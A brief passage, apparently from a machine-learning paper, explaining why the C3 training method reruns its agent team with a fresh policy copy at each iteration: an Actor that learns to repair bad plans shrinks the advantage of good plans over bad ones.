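Training also changes the contrasts. Once the Actor learns to repair bad plans, for example, a good plan has less advantage over a bad one. C3 therefore takes a new copy of the policy and reruns the team at every iteration.
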